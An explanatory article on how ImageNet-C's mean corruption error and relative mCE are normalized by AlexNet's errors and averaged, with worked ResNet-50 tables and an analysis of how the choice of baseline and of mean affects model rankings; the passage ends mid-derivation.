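# How mean corruption error scores are normalized and averaged

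## How ImageNet-C turns 75 error rates into one score

Mean corruption error (mCE) measures how often an image classifier fails on pictures damaged by noise, blur, weather or compression, so lower scores are better. The calculation compares the classifier's error rates on 75 sets of damaged images with those of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the comparisons into a single percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) proposed the score and the test images, called ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. The conference version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), kept the formulas and result tables and added a remark on the choice of divisor.

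The classifiers rank a fixed list of labels for each image, with 1,000 labels in the standard ImageNet task. Top-1 error is the share of images whose top-ranked label is wrong. Clean error is the top-1 error on uncorrupted test images.

AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, started the run of deep networks on ImageNet and has a clean error of 43.5%. VGG is a family of deeper networks from 2014 that stack many layers of small filters. ResNet, from 2015, adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which made much deeper networks practical to train. The fifty-layer version, ResNet-50, has a clean error of 23.9% and is the usual starting point for work on robustness. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or mirrored ones.

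### The test images

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote algorithms that add fifteen types of corruption, in four groups, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which consists of scattered wrong-coloured pixels that bit errors can cause. The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object. The weather group has snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness, which is included because daylight varies. The digital group has contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture), pixelation and JPEG compression.

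Each corruption type comes at five severity levels, which the authors describe as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Fifteen types at five levels make 75 test sets, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the damage also varies within a level, so no two images share the same fog cloud.

The ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. The notes to the ImageNet-C code, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend testing on these stored files rather than regenerating the damage in memory, so that everyone tests on the same images.

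The score is meant for networks that have not trained on the benchmark's corruptions. In the preprint, the benchmark's creators ruled out training on any of the 75. In the conference version, they only discouraged it and told researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. They allowed cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning, they supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) that do not count towards the score. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) nevertheless averages over all nineteen types, on versions of the benchmark built from the small images of the CIFAR datasets.

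### Corruption error, one type at a time

Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity level $s$. The corruption error (CE) of $f$ on that type is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^f + E_{2,c}^f + E_{3,c}^f + E_{4,c}^f + E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{3,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{4,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

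and mCE is the plain mean of the fifteen CEs, usually in percent.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error rates because corruption types differ in difficulty. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so an error rate of 50% would be good on fog but poor on brightness. Averaged over the five severity levels, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the brightness images and 92.3% of the impulse-noise images. Dividing by those numbers gives the ratio of each model's error rate to AlexNet's on the same images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich consider these ratios comparable enough to average.

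The conference version adds that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is wrong on every image. Dividing by that baseline changes nothing, so the score becomes the raw mean corruption error, the ordinary average of the 75 error rates. The remark is surprising because the division was introduced to correct for difficulty, which a constant divisor cannot do. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* makes the narrower and safer point that dividing by a fixed reference model's errors rescales each corruption type by a constant, so it cannot change which model does better on any single type. It can change which model does better on average, because it alters how much each type counts.

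Later benchmarks have used other baselines. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses the model with the lowest accuracy on undamaged input, by analogy with AlexNet. That model is Gemma-3-12B on one question set and Molmo2-8B on the other. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) applies the formula to time series and divides by the errors of SeasonalNaive, a simple forecasting rule.

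The forecasting benchmark also gives a decent argument for an outside reference. Suppose a new version of a model makes twice as many errors as the old one on both clean and damaged inputs. Dividing its error on damaged inputs by its own error on clean inputs would leave the score unchanged and hide the decline, while dividing by a fixed reference model's error would double the score.

### ResNet-50 worked through

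Hendrycks and Dietterich report AlexNet's fifteen average errors and the CEs and relative CEs of six other networks. (Relative CE measures the rise in error above clean error; its formula appears further down.) The table below shows AlexNet's errors beside the ResNet-50 results. Each ResNet-50 error rate in the table is the CE times AlexNet's error, and may be off by up to half a point because the published CEs are whole numbers.

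| Group | Corruption type | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%), worked back | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 | 104 |
| Noise | Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 107 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 107 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 | 97 |
| Blur | Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 126 |
| Blur | Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 | 107 |
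| Blur | Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 | 101 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 | 97 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 79 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 62 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 89 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 146 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 | 111 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 132 |

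For Gaussian noise, AlexNet is wrong on 88.6% of the images across the five levels and ResNet-50 on about 70.9%. Dividing 70.9 by 88.6 gives 0.80, or a CE of 80. The other fourteen rows work the same way. The fifteen CEs in the table add up to 1,153, which gives a mean of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, presumably because it averages the exact ratios rather than the rounded CEs.

For each corruption type, the formula adds up a model's error rates over the five severity levels and divides by the baseline's total. It then averages these ratios across types. Adding before dividing affects the score. Suppose there were only two levels, and the baseline got 40% wrong at the mild level and 90% at the strong one, while a new model got 20% and 90%. Adding first gives 110/130, or 85%. Dividing at each level and then averaging gives the mean of 50% and 100%, which is 75%. The rule that Hendrycks and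 Dietterich chose therefore gives less credit for improvement at mild levels, where there are fewer errors to remove. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, states that it uses the "ratio-of-sums definition", which helps because "the average of the errors divided by the baseline's" could mean either calculation.

OpenMMLab's open-source image classification library implements the two steps in *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*. The code pools all images of one corruption type across severity levels, computes a single error rate, divides it by a stored AlexNet value, and then averages over types. Pooling gives the same result as summing the error rates over severity levels because every level has the same number of images. The AlexNet values are stored to six decimals. The value for Gaussian noise is 0.886428, which corresponds to exactly 221,607 wrong answers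 on 250,000 images.

This code averages over whatever corruption types are in the data and always divides by AlexNet's average over all five severity levels. It labels the result "mCE" even when someone runs it on only nine types or on level 5 alone.

### Reading the scale

AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a model that made no mistakes on any damaged image would score 0. Scores can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, scores 104.4 even though its clean error is slightly lower than AlexNet's, largely because its CE on JPEG compression is 134.

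A model that is wrong on every image scores about 129. This is not a published figure. It comes from dividing 100 by each of AlexNet's fifteen errors in the table and averaging the results. The ratios range from 108% on impulse noise, where AlexNet is nearly always wrong, to 177% on brightness. Averaging AlexNet's fifteen errors first (78.9%) and then dividing 100 by that average would give a maximum score of 127 instead.

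ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its average error on damaged images, calculated from the table, is about 61%. The mCE also isn't exactly the ratio of ResNet-50's total mistakes to AlexNet's, although the two are close for this model. Some papers avoid the percentage sign and write mCE as a fraction. In *uTHCD-C*, the best network, ConvNeXt, has an mCE of 0.75, against 1.00 for the reference, a sixteen-layer VGG network.

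The notes accompanying the ImageNet-C code list mean corruption error scores for methods that keep the ResNet-50 design and change the training or parts of the network. The plain ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, and the best entry, which combines two data-augmentation methods, scores 53.6%. That entry's error on clean images is 24.2%, slightly worse than the plain network's 23.85%, so it improved only on corrupted images. Larger networks also score better without special training. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 62.2% for ResNeXt-101, a bigger relative of ResNet.

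### Relative mCE, and where the brackets go

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is good at classifying images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a second score for how much a classifier loses when the images get worse. Imagine one model with a clean error of 40% and an average error of 50% on damaged images, and another with 20% and 45%. The second makes fewer mistakes throughout, but damage costs it 25 points and costs the first only 10. Relative mCE measures that loss. (The authors motivate it as a gap between "the mCE and the clean data error", which is loose wording, since mCE is a ratio to AlexNet and clean error is not. The formula itself subtracts errors from errors.)

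As printed in both versions of the paper, the numerator of relative CE is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f$$

and the denominator is the same expression for AlexNet. There are no brackets inside the sum, so a reader can take it in two ways. Either clean error comes off at every severity level, five times in all, or it comes off once, after the five errors have been added.

The published results settle the matter. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, subtracting at every level gives an average rise of 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points. AlexNet's rise is 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points. The ratio is 104%, and 104 is what the authors' table shows. Subtracting once gives (354.4 − 23.9) / (443.0 − 43.5), or 83%. JPEG compression separates the readings further, at 133% against 81%, where the table has 132. Repeating the check on all fifteen types, the every-level reading lands within two points of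 the published number each time, which is about what rounding allows. The correct formula is therefore

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

and relative mCE is the mean of the fifteen values.

The single-subtraction reading reverses the comparison between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. ResNet-50's published relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" interprets this as a sign that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. With a single subtraction, ResNet-50 would score about 80 (again by arithmetic from the rounded table), well ahead of AlexNet.

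Later papers use both the ambiguous formula and the corrected one. *PDA* (2019), a paper on data augmentation, reproduces the expression without brackets. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) adds the brackets and repeats the 105 for ResNet-50, and *DFM-X* (2023) also places clean error inside the sum.

On the relative mCE scale, AlexNet again scores 100, and 0 means that corruption does not increase a model's error. A model that misclassifies every image, clean or corrupted, therefore also scores 0. Relative mCE is hard to interpret without the clean error, and the ImageNet-C paper reports the two together.

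### Choices inside the score

Measuring robustness doesn't require most of the details of this calculation. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose to divide by AlexNet's error rates, and they say another model would have worked. Whether to subtract clean error is a separate choice, and it can change how models rank. ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on mean corruption error but loses to it on the relative version, which subtracts clean error.

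The mean gives each corruption type one fifteenth of the total, so the three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the score and the four kinds of blur over a quarter. The ImageNet-C paper's general definition of corruption robustness instead weights corruptions by roughly how often they occur in the real world. Hendrycks and Dietterich also chose the severity levels, and the sum treats level 3 fog and level 3 JPEG compression as the same severity, though the formula doesn't ensure that they are equally damaging.

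## Rescoring the first ImageNet-C results without AlexNet

Replacing AlexNet with another baseline model does not change the ranking of the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main results table. But simple algebra shows that changing the baseline can change the ranking in other cases, so their remark that "any baseline will do" is false as a general rule.

### What the division does to the average

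Write $E_c^f$ for a model's error on corruption type $c$, averaged over the five severity levels, and $b_c$ for the baseline's, so that each corruption error is $E_c^f/b_c$. The numbers $b_c$ are the same for every model, so mCE is a sum of raw errors with fixed multipliers. Scaling the multipliers so that they add up to one turns the sum into a weighted mean:

$$\text{mCE}^f = B\sum_{c=1}^{15} w_c E_c^f, \qquad w_c = \frac{1/b_c}{\sum_{k} 1/b_k}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{b_k}$$

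For AlexNet, $B$ is 1.293, the 129% that a model scores when it gets every image wrong. The weights affect rankings, but this constant does not.

The score gives the fifteen corruption errors equal weight, but the weight of a point of raw error depends on AlexNet's error for that corruption type. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), a paper on adapting classifiers to new kinds of image, lists AlexNet's errors to six decimals, and the weights can be calculated from them. Brightness gets 9.1% of the weight, JPEG compression 8.5%, elastic transformation 8.0% and pixelation 7.2%. The other eleven types each get less than the 6.7% they would have in a plain average, with impulse noise lowest at 5.6%. The three noise types together get 17% of the weight on raw errors, instead of the 20% they would have in a plain average.

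One point of error on brightness therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise (92.3 divided by 56.5). Classifying one more brightness image in every hundred correctly lowers a model's mCE by about 0.12 points, while the same improvement on impulse noise lowers it by about 0.07.

A model's mCE equals its total number of mistakes divided by AlexNet's on a particular kind of test set. In that set, the number of images of each corruption type varies so that AlexNet makes the same number of mistakes on every type. This would take about 1,630 brightness images for every 1,000 with impulse noise.

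The best argument for this mix, which does not resemble the pictures that real cameras take, is that it rewards proportional progress. A model that halves AlexNet's error on brightness (from 56.5% to 28%) gets the same credit as one that halves it on impulse noise (from 92.3% to 46%), even though the improvement on impulse noise means many more images are classified correctly. The raw mean is better for estimating how many corrupted images a model will get wrong, but there is a reason to prefer the ratios if each corruption type is treated as a separate problem with AlexNet as the baseline.

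### The seven networks

The multiplication that gave ResNet-50's raw errors also gives those of the other six networks. All the columns below except mCE are calculated from rounded published figures, so they are approximate. VGG-19+BN is the 19-layer VGG network with batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales the signals inside a network.

| Network | mCE (published) | Raw mean corruption error (%) | Raw mean as % of AlexNet's | Geometric mean of the fifteen CEs |
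|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| VGG-19+BN | 81.6 | 64.5 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 66.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |
| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 70.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| VGG-11 | 93.5 | 73.8 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 78.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 104.4 | 82.1 | 104.0 | 104.1 |

Every column gives the same order. Rounding can't be responsible for that, because the closest neighbours in the raw column are 2.4 points apart.

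Measured errors for three of these networks are within 0.2 percentage points of the rebuilt ones in the table. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports average accuracies on ImageNet-C of 39.2% for ResNet-50, 35.4% for VGG-19+BN and 32.9% for ResNet-18, which correspond to errors of 60.8%, 64.6% and 67.1%.

The order is this stable because in most pairs of networks, one has lower error on every corruption type. ResNet-50 has a lower corruption error than VGG-19+BN on all fifteen types, so no choice of baseline could put VGG-19+BN ahead. The most evenly matched neighbours in the ranking are ResNet-18 and VGG-19+BN. ResNet-18 does better on glass blur, elastic transformation and pixelation, by a total of about 9 points of raw error, and worse on the other twelve types, by a total of about 45.

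To reverse that pair, a baseline would have to make the three types count about five times as much as the rest. Its error on them would have to be about a fifth of its error elsewhere, such as 16% against 80%. If all the rounding errors favored a reversal, a factor a little above three could be enough. No network in the table varies that much. AlexNet's highest error is 1.6 times its lowest, and the largest ratio among the seven networks is ResNet-50's, at 2.4. Any of the seven could therefore have been the baseline without changing the order.

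So the authors' remark is right about their own results.

### Two baselines, two winners

A small example disproves the general rule. Suppose there are only two corruption types, and model X gets 40% wrong on one and 60% on the other, while model Y gets 50% and 47%. The table gives their scores against five baselines, using both the ordinary average of the ratios and their geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product). Lower scores are better.

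| Baseline's errors on the two types | X, average ratio | Y, average ratio | X, geometric mean | Y, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.722 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| 100% and 100% | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.485 |
| X itself (40% and 60%) | 1.000 | 1.017 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Y itself (50% and 47%) | 1.038 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.000 |

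Whether X or Y has the lower average ratio depends on the baseline. X does when the baseline's error rates on the two corruption types are 50% and 90%, and Y does when they are 90% and 60%. X's error rate is 10 points lower than Y's on the first type and 13 points higher on the second. X therefore has the lower average ratio whenever 10 divided by the baseline's first error rate exceeds 13 divided by its second, which happens exactly when the second is more than 1.3 times the first.

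In the last two rows, whichever of X and Y is the baseline looks better than the other. This bias is general, because the corruption types on which the baseline has the lowest error get the most weight. Models with strengths similar to the baseline's get some of the same benefit.

The same reasoning works for fifteen types. Suppose one model has a lower mean raw error than another, winning by a total of W points on some types and losing by a total of L points on the others. A baseline can reverse the raw order only if its highest error divided by its lowest is larger than W/L. For AlexNet that quotient is 1.63, so the model also wins on mCE if W is more than 1.63 times L, whatever types are involved.

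Changing the baseline can therefore reverse the ranking of two models only if their raw errors are close and they do better on different corruption types. If one network is better on all or nearly all types, the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking.

A more accurate baseline is also riskier, because its error rates can vary more between corruption types. AlexNet is wrong on more than half the images of every type, and error rates cannot exceed 100%, so its highest error rate is less than twice its lowest. A strong model might be wrong on 5% of the images of an easy type and 50% of a hard one, so each percentage point of error on the easy type would count ten times as much. If a baseline made no mistakes on some type, the score would be undefined.

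### Geometric means, and an older argument about computers

In the two-type example, the geometric mean puts Y ahead of X every time, and always by the same 1%. This isn't luck. For any model $f$,

$$\left(\prod_{c=1}^{15}\frac{E_c^f}{b_c}\right)^{1/15} = \frac{\left(\prod_{c=1}^{15} E_c^f\right)^{1/15}}{\left(\prod_{c=1}^{15} b_c\right)^{1/15}}$$

The baseline appears only in the denominator, which is the same number for every model. Changing the baseline multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so it can't alter their order or ratios.

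Computer engineers argued over this point decades before ImageNet-C existed. To rate a machine with a single number, they timed it on a set of programs, divided each time by a reference machine's time, and averaged the ratios. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that using the arithmetic mean for this leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean instead.

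Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, agreed that the geometric mean gives consistent rankings but called it "consistently wrong". He judged machines by the total time they need to finish a given amount of work. In an example he took from Fleming and Wallace's paper, two programs make up 60% and 40% of the work. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on them, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 28, 38 and 32, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which make Y the fastest.

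*Choosing the Right Mean*, a teaching text on the same problem, describes a similar case in which two computers have equal geometric means although one takes 9.1 times as long in total to run both programs. Rating them as equal would be fair only for a user who ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. With three or more computers, in general no mix of programs would match the geometric means.

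The same objection applies to image classifiers, with mistakes in place of seconds. The raw mean corruption error is the probability that a model misclassifies an image drawn at random from the 75 test sets. Up to the constant $B$, mCE is also such a probability, but the draw favours the corruption types AlexNet found easier. The geometric mean isn't the expected error for any fixed mix of images. A model that gets 1% wrong on one type and 99% on another has a geometric mean of 9.95, while a model that gets 10% wrong on both has a geometric mean of 10. The first model therefore scores better despite making five times as many mistakes. If it made no mistakes on the first type, its score would be zero however badly it did on the second.

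The geometric mean also has defenders. *Confusion by All Means* (Iqbal and John, 2010) sets out the engineer John Mashey's case for it. A user who knows which programs will run, and how often, should weight the times accordingly. But a benchmark is usually a sample from a much larger population of programs that nobody can list, so the aim is to estimate a typical ratio. An average of ratios should also be consistent in both directions, so that if machine A is twice as fast as B on average, B is half as fast as A. Arithmetic means of ratios lack this property.

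In the ImageNet-C results, swapping the baseline and the scored model does not give exactly the reciprocal score, but the difference is small. With AlexNet as the baseline, ResNet-50's rounded corruption errors average 76.9%, which has a reciprocal of 130%. Scoring AlexNet against ResNet-50 gives 131.5%.

Mashey's argument depends on the ratios following a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Iqbal and John tested this on the published results of SPEC, an organization that maintains standard sets of test programs and reports geometric means. For the integer programs, only 526 of 2,125 machines had results compatible with a lognormal distribution under the Shapiro-Wilk test. Most of the failures were due to one program, a quantum mechanics simulation that compilers could make run in parallel. Manufacturers could raise their overall score by tuning for that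 program alone. When it was removed, more than 97% of the machines passed the test. Model developers could similarly lower a geometric mean sharply by nearly eliminating errors on one corruption type.

The choice matters so little for the seven networks because, as Iqbal and John explain, the arithmetic and geometric means nearly coincide when the ratios lie close together. They measure the spread by the standard deviation divided by the mean. This averaged 0.41 even among the well-behaved machines on the integer programs, but it is about 0.10 for ResNet-50's fifteen corruption errors.

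Smith's own remedy, adding up the results first and dividing by the reference machine's total at the end, seems best for a reader who wants a reference point that can't affect the ranking. mCE does this across severity levels but not across corruption types. Doing it across both gives the fourth column of the seven-network table, the raw mean as a percentage of AlexNet's. This figure still puts AlexNet at 100 and is still proportional to the number of mistakes. But it can't adjust for differences in difficulty between corruption types, which was the purpose of the division.

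### Looking for a reversal in published results

When a paper prints both scores for ImageNet models, neither has to be reconstructed. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* gives average accuracy and mCE for six pretrained networks, before and after changing the statistics that their batch-normalization layers use. Across these twelve pairs of scores, higher accuracy always goes with lower mCE, from ResNet-18 before the change (32.9% accuracy, 84.7 mCE) to DenseNet-161 after it (54.7% accuracy, 57.4 mCE).

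*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) defines the two scores side by side. The paper tests the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB), a training objective that limits how much information about an image a network keeps. Its journal version lists fourteen ResNets that differ in depth, width, data augmentation and training objective. The raw mean runs from 41.4% to 60.9% and mCE from 52.6 to 77.0, and both scores again rank the networks in the same order. Two of the networks tie on both scores, at 45.5% and 57.8.

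Neither paper has a pair of ImageNet models that mCE and the raw mean rank differently, and no other published example on ImageNet has been found. The closest example is on CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark with small images and ten classes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses an ordinarily trained network as the baseline there, so that network's mCE is 1.000 by construction. Its average accuracy over the corruptions is 77.3%. Another model in the same table has an average accuracy of 81.0%, which means it makes 16% fewer mistakes than the baseline, but its mCE is 1.083, which is 8% worse.

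An exact identity shows what must have happened. Writing $\text{CE}_c$ for $E_c^f/b_c$ and a bar for the average over corruption types,

$$\text{mCE}^f = \frac{\bar{E}^f}{\bar{b}} - \frac{\text{cov}(b_c, \text{CE}_c)}{\bar{b}}$$

The first term is the model's raw mean error divided by the baseline's. The covariance is positive when the model's ratios tend to be higher on the types where the baseline makes more errors, and negative when they tend to be lower. For the CIFAR model, the first term is 0.84 and mCE is 1.08, so the covariance is strongly negative. That model did worse than the baseline on types where the baseline made few errors, and on those types even a small increase in error raises the ratio a lot. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with AlexNet as the baseline, the first term is 0.773 and mCE is 0.767, so the covariance is close to zero.

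In the journal table, replacing AlexNet with a stronger baseline does reverse the ranking of two ImageNet networks. The fourteen networks include a 152-layer ResNet trained with the ordinary objective and a 50-layer ResNet trained with CEB, both without the extra data augmentation. The 50-layer network is better on all three kinds of noise, by 2 to 3 points each. The 152-layer network is better on all four kinds of blur, by 2 to 4 points each, and on elastic transformation. Over the fifteen corruption types, the deeper network's leads add up to 13.6 points and its deficits to 13.2, so the two are nearly even overall.

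Published mCE puts the deeper network ahead, at 71.9 against 72.0, and so does the raw mean, at 56.8% against 56.9%. Dividing instead by the errors of the plain ResNet-50 in the same table gives 93.41 for the deeper network and 93.35 for the fifty-layer one, which is now ahead. The reason is that ResNet-50 copes much better with fog than AlexNet does, so fog's weight rises from 6.3% to 8.3%, while that of elastic transformation falls from 8.0% to 6.9%. The fifty-layer network is better on fog and worse on elastic transformation. (These scores are arithmetic on errors that the table gives to one decimal. Rounding is unlikely to have produced the reversal, but in the worst case it could have.)

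The gap is less than a tenth of a point in each direction, too small to justify choosing one network over another. But differences of that size do decide places in results tables. Hendrycks and Dietterich report scores within 0.3 points of each other for three quite different designs: 73.3 for a Multigrid network, 73.4 for DenseNet-121 and 73.6 for an MSDNet. They also observe that the Multigrid network is noticeably better than the MSDNet on noise, the group that gets the least weight when errors are divided by AlexNet's.

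## Relative mCE and the claim that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error on ImageNet fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich attributed the drop in mCE mostly to the drop in clean error. Their evidence was relative mCE, on which AlexNet scores 100, ResNet-18 103.9, ResNet-50 105.0, and VGG-11 123.3, the worst of the seven networks. No network in the table beats AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet, corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

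They were not quite consistent about the strength of the claim. In the caption to their graph, they describe robustness as declining, which ResNet's relative mCE of 105 against AlexNet's 100 hardly supports. In the 2018 preprint they also inferred that networks must still be below human level, and called "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman". The conference version keeps that phrase, but its results tables include no human scores, so the comparison relies on earlier experiments by other researchers. The claim also doesn't extend beyond ResNet, since the DenseNets and ResNeXts in the same paper score below 100 on relative mCE.

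### What the divisors do

Relative mCE divides by AlexNet's rises in error, which differ far more between corruption types than its errors do. AlexNet's error on impulse noise is only 1.6 times its error on brightness, but its rise in error is 3.75 times as large (48.8 points versus 13.0). One point of error on brightness therefore counts 3.75 times as much as one point on impulse noise. The table shows six of the fifteen corruption types. The relative CEs are published, and the other figures are calculated from rounded published figures.

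| Corruption type | AlexNet's rise (points) | ResNet-50's rise (points) | ResNet-50's relative CE | Share of the weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 13.0 | 8.3 | 62 | 15.7 |
| JPEG compression | 17.2 | 22.8 | 132 | 11.9 |
| Elastic transformation | 21.1 | 31.0 | 146 | 9.7 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 30.2 | 79 | 5.3 |
| Glass blur | 39.1 | 49.6 | 126 | 5.2 |
| Impulse noise | 48.8 | 52.7 | 107 | 4.2 |

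ResNet-50 loses about 10 more points of accuracy than AlexNet on both glass blur and elastic transformation, but this raises its relative CE by 26 points on glass blur and 46 on elastic transformation. In relative mCE, brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation together have 37% of the weight, compared with 26% in ordinary mCE and 20% in a plain average.

ResNet-50's relative mCE is still worse than AlexNet's when the three types with these small divisors are left out. Without elastic transformation, JPEG compression and brightness, it is 102.9, compared with 100 for AlexNet. Leaving out only elastic transformation and JPEG compression lowers it to about 99.8, just better than AlexNet's. But that choice favors ResNet-50, because it removes its two worst types and keeps brightness, which is its best type and has the smallest divisor of all. Whether ResNet-50 scores worse than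 AlexNet therefore depends on which types are in the benchmark.

Removing the division by AlexNet's values altogether also makes little difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) does this but confusingly keeps the name "relative mCE". It defines the score as a model's average error on corrupted images minus its clean error. By that definition AlexNet scores 35.4 and ResNet-50 scores 37.1, which is 104.7% of AlexNet's score and almost the same as the published 105.0.

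Another option is to change the baseline model. *PDE+* (2023), a paper on generalization, uses ResNet-18 as the baseline on the small-image versions of the benchmark. On ImageNet-C, that baseline gives AlexNet 98.6, ResNet-18 100 and ResNet-50 100.5. With ResNet-50 as the baseline, AlexNet scores 99.1. AlexNet stays ahead, but its lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from five points to two and then to one. "Barely changed" is therefore a fair description of the rise in error, though it is less clear that the rise in error is the right thing to compare.

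### Seven networks, two allowances for clean error

Besides subtracting clean error, the other common way to account for it is to divide a model's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. *RobustFormer* (2024), a paper on pre-training for images and videos, gives both measures. Its "absolute robustness" is one minus the drop in accuracy, with accuracies as fractions. Its "relative robustness" is one minus the ratio of that drop to clean accuracy, which equals the fraction of clean accuracy retained. Despite its name, relative mCE belongs with absolute robustness, because it subtracts clean error before doing any division.

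The table applies both to the seven networks, listed in order of mCE. The first three columns of numbers are published values. The last three are calculated from them and from the raw mean corruption errors rebuilt earlier, so they are approximate.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Accuracy drop (points) | Accuracy retained (%) | Corrupted error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
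| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 37.1 | 51.3 | 2.55 |
| VGG-19+BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 2.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 36.7 | 47.4 | 2.22 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 2.55 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 42.8 | 37.9 | 2.38 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 1.81 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 40.3 | 30.8 | 1.96 |

AlexNet loses the least accuracy of the seven networks on corrupted images, and ranking them by this drop gives the same order as relative mCE. Ranking them by the share of clean accuracy they keep gives the same order as mCE and puts AlexNet sixth. ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet keeps a little over a third.

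Some of the gaps are small. ResNet-18's drop is 0.4 points smaller than ResNet-50's, which is within rounding. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reports corrupted-image accuracies that, with the same clean errors, give both ResNets a drop of 36.9 points. VGG-11 retains only slightly more of its accuracy than AlexNet. But AlexNet retains 14 points less than ResNet-50, a gap far too large for rounding to explain.

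The last column, which divides errors instead of accuracies, shows that division does not always favour the better network. AlexNet's error rate rises 1.81-fold on damaged images and ResNet-50's rises 2.55-fold, so AlexNet is far ahead, and SqueezeNet, last on mCE, is second. Depending on the measure, the same accuracies on clean and damaged images (56.5% and 21.1% for AlexNet, 76.1% and 39.0% for ResNet-50) can show that robustness improved a lot, fell slightly or got much worse.

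### Why subtracting and dividing disagree

Write $A$ for clean accuracy and $C$ for average accuracy on corrupted images. The drop is $D = A - C$, and the accuracy retained is $R = C/A$, so

$$D = A(1 - R)$$

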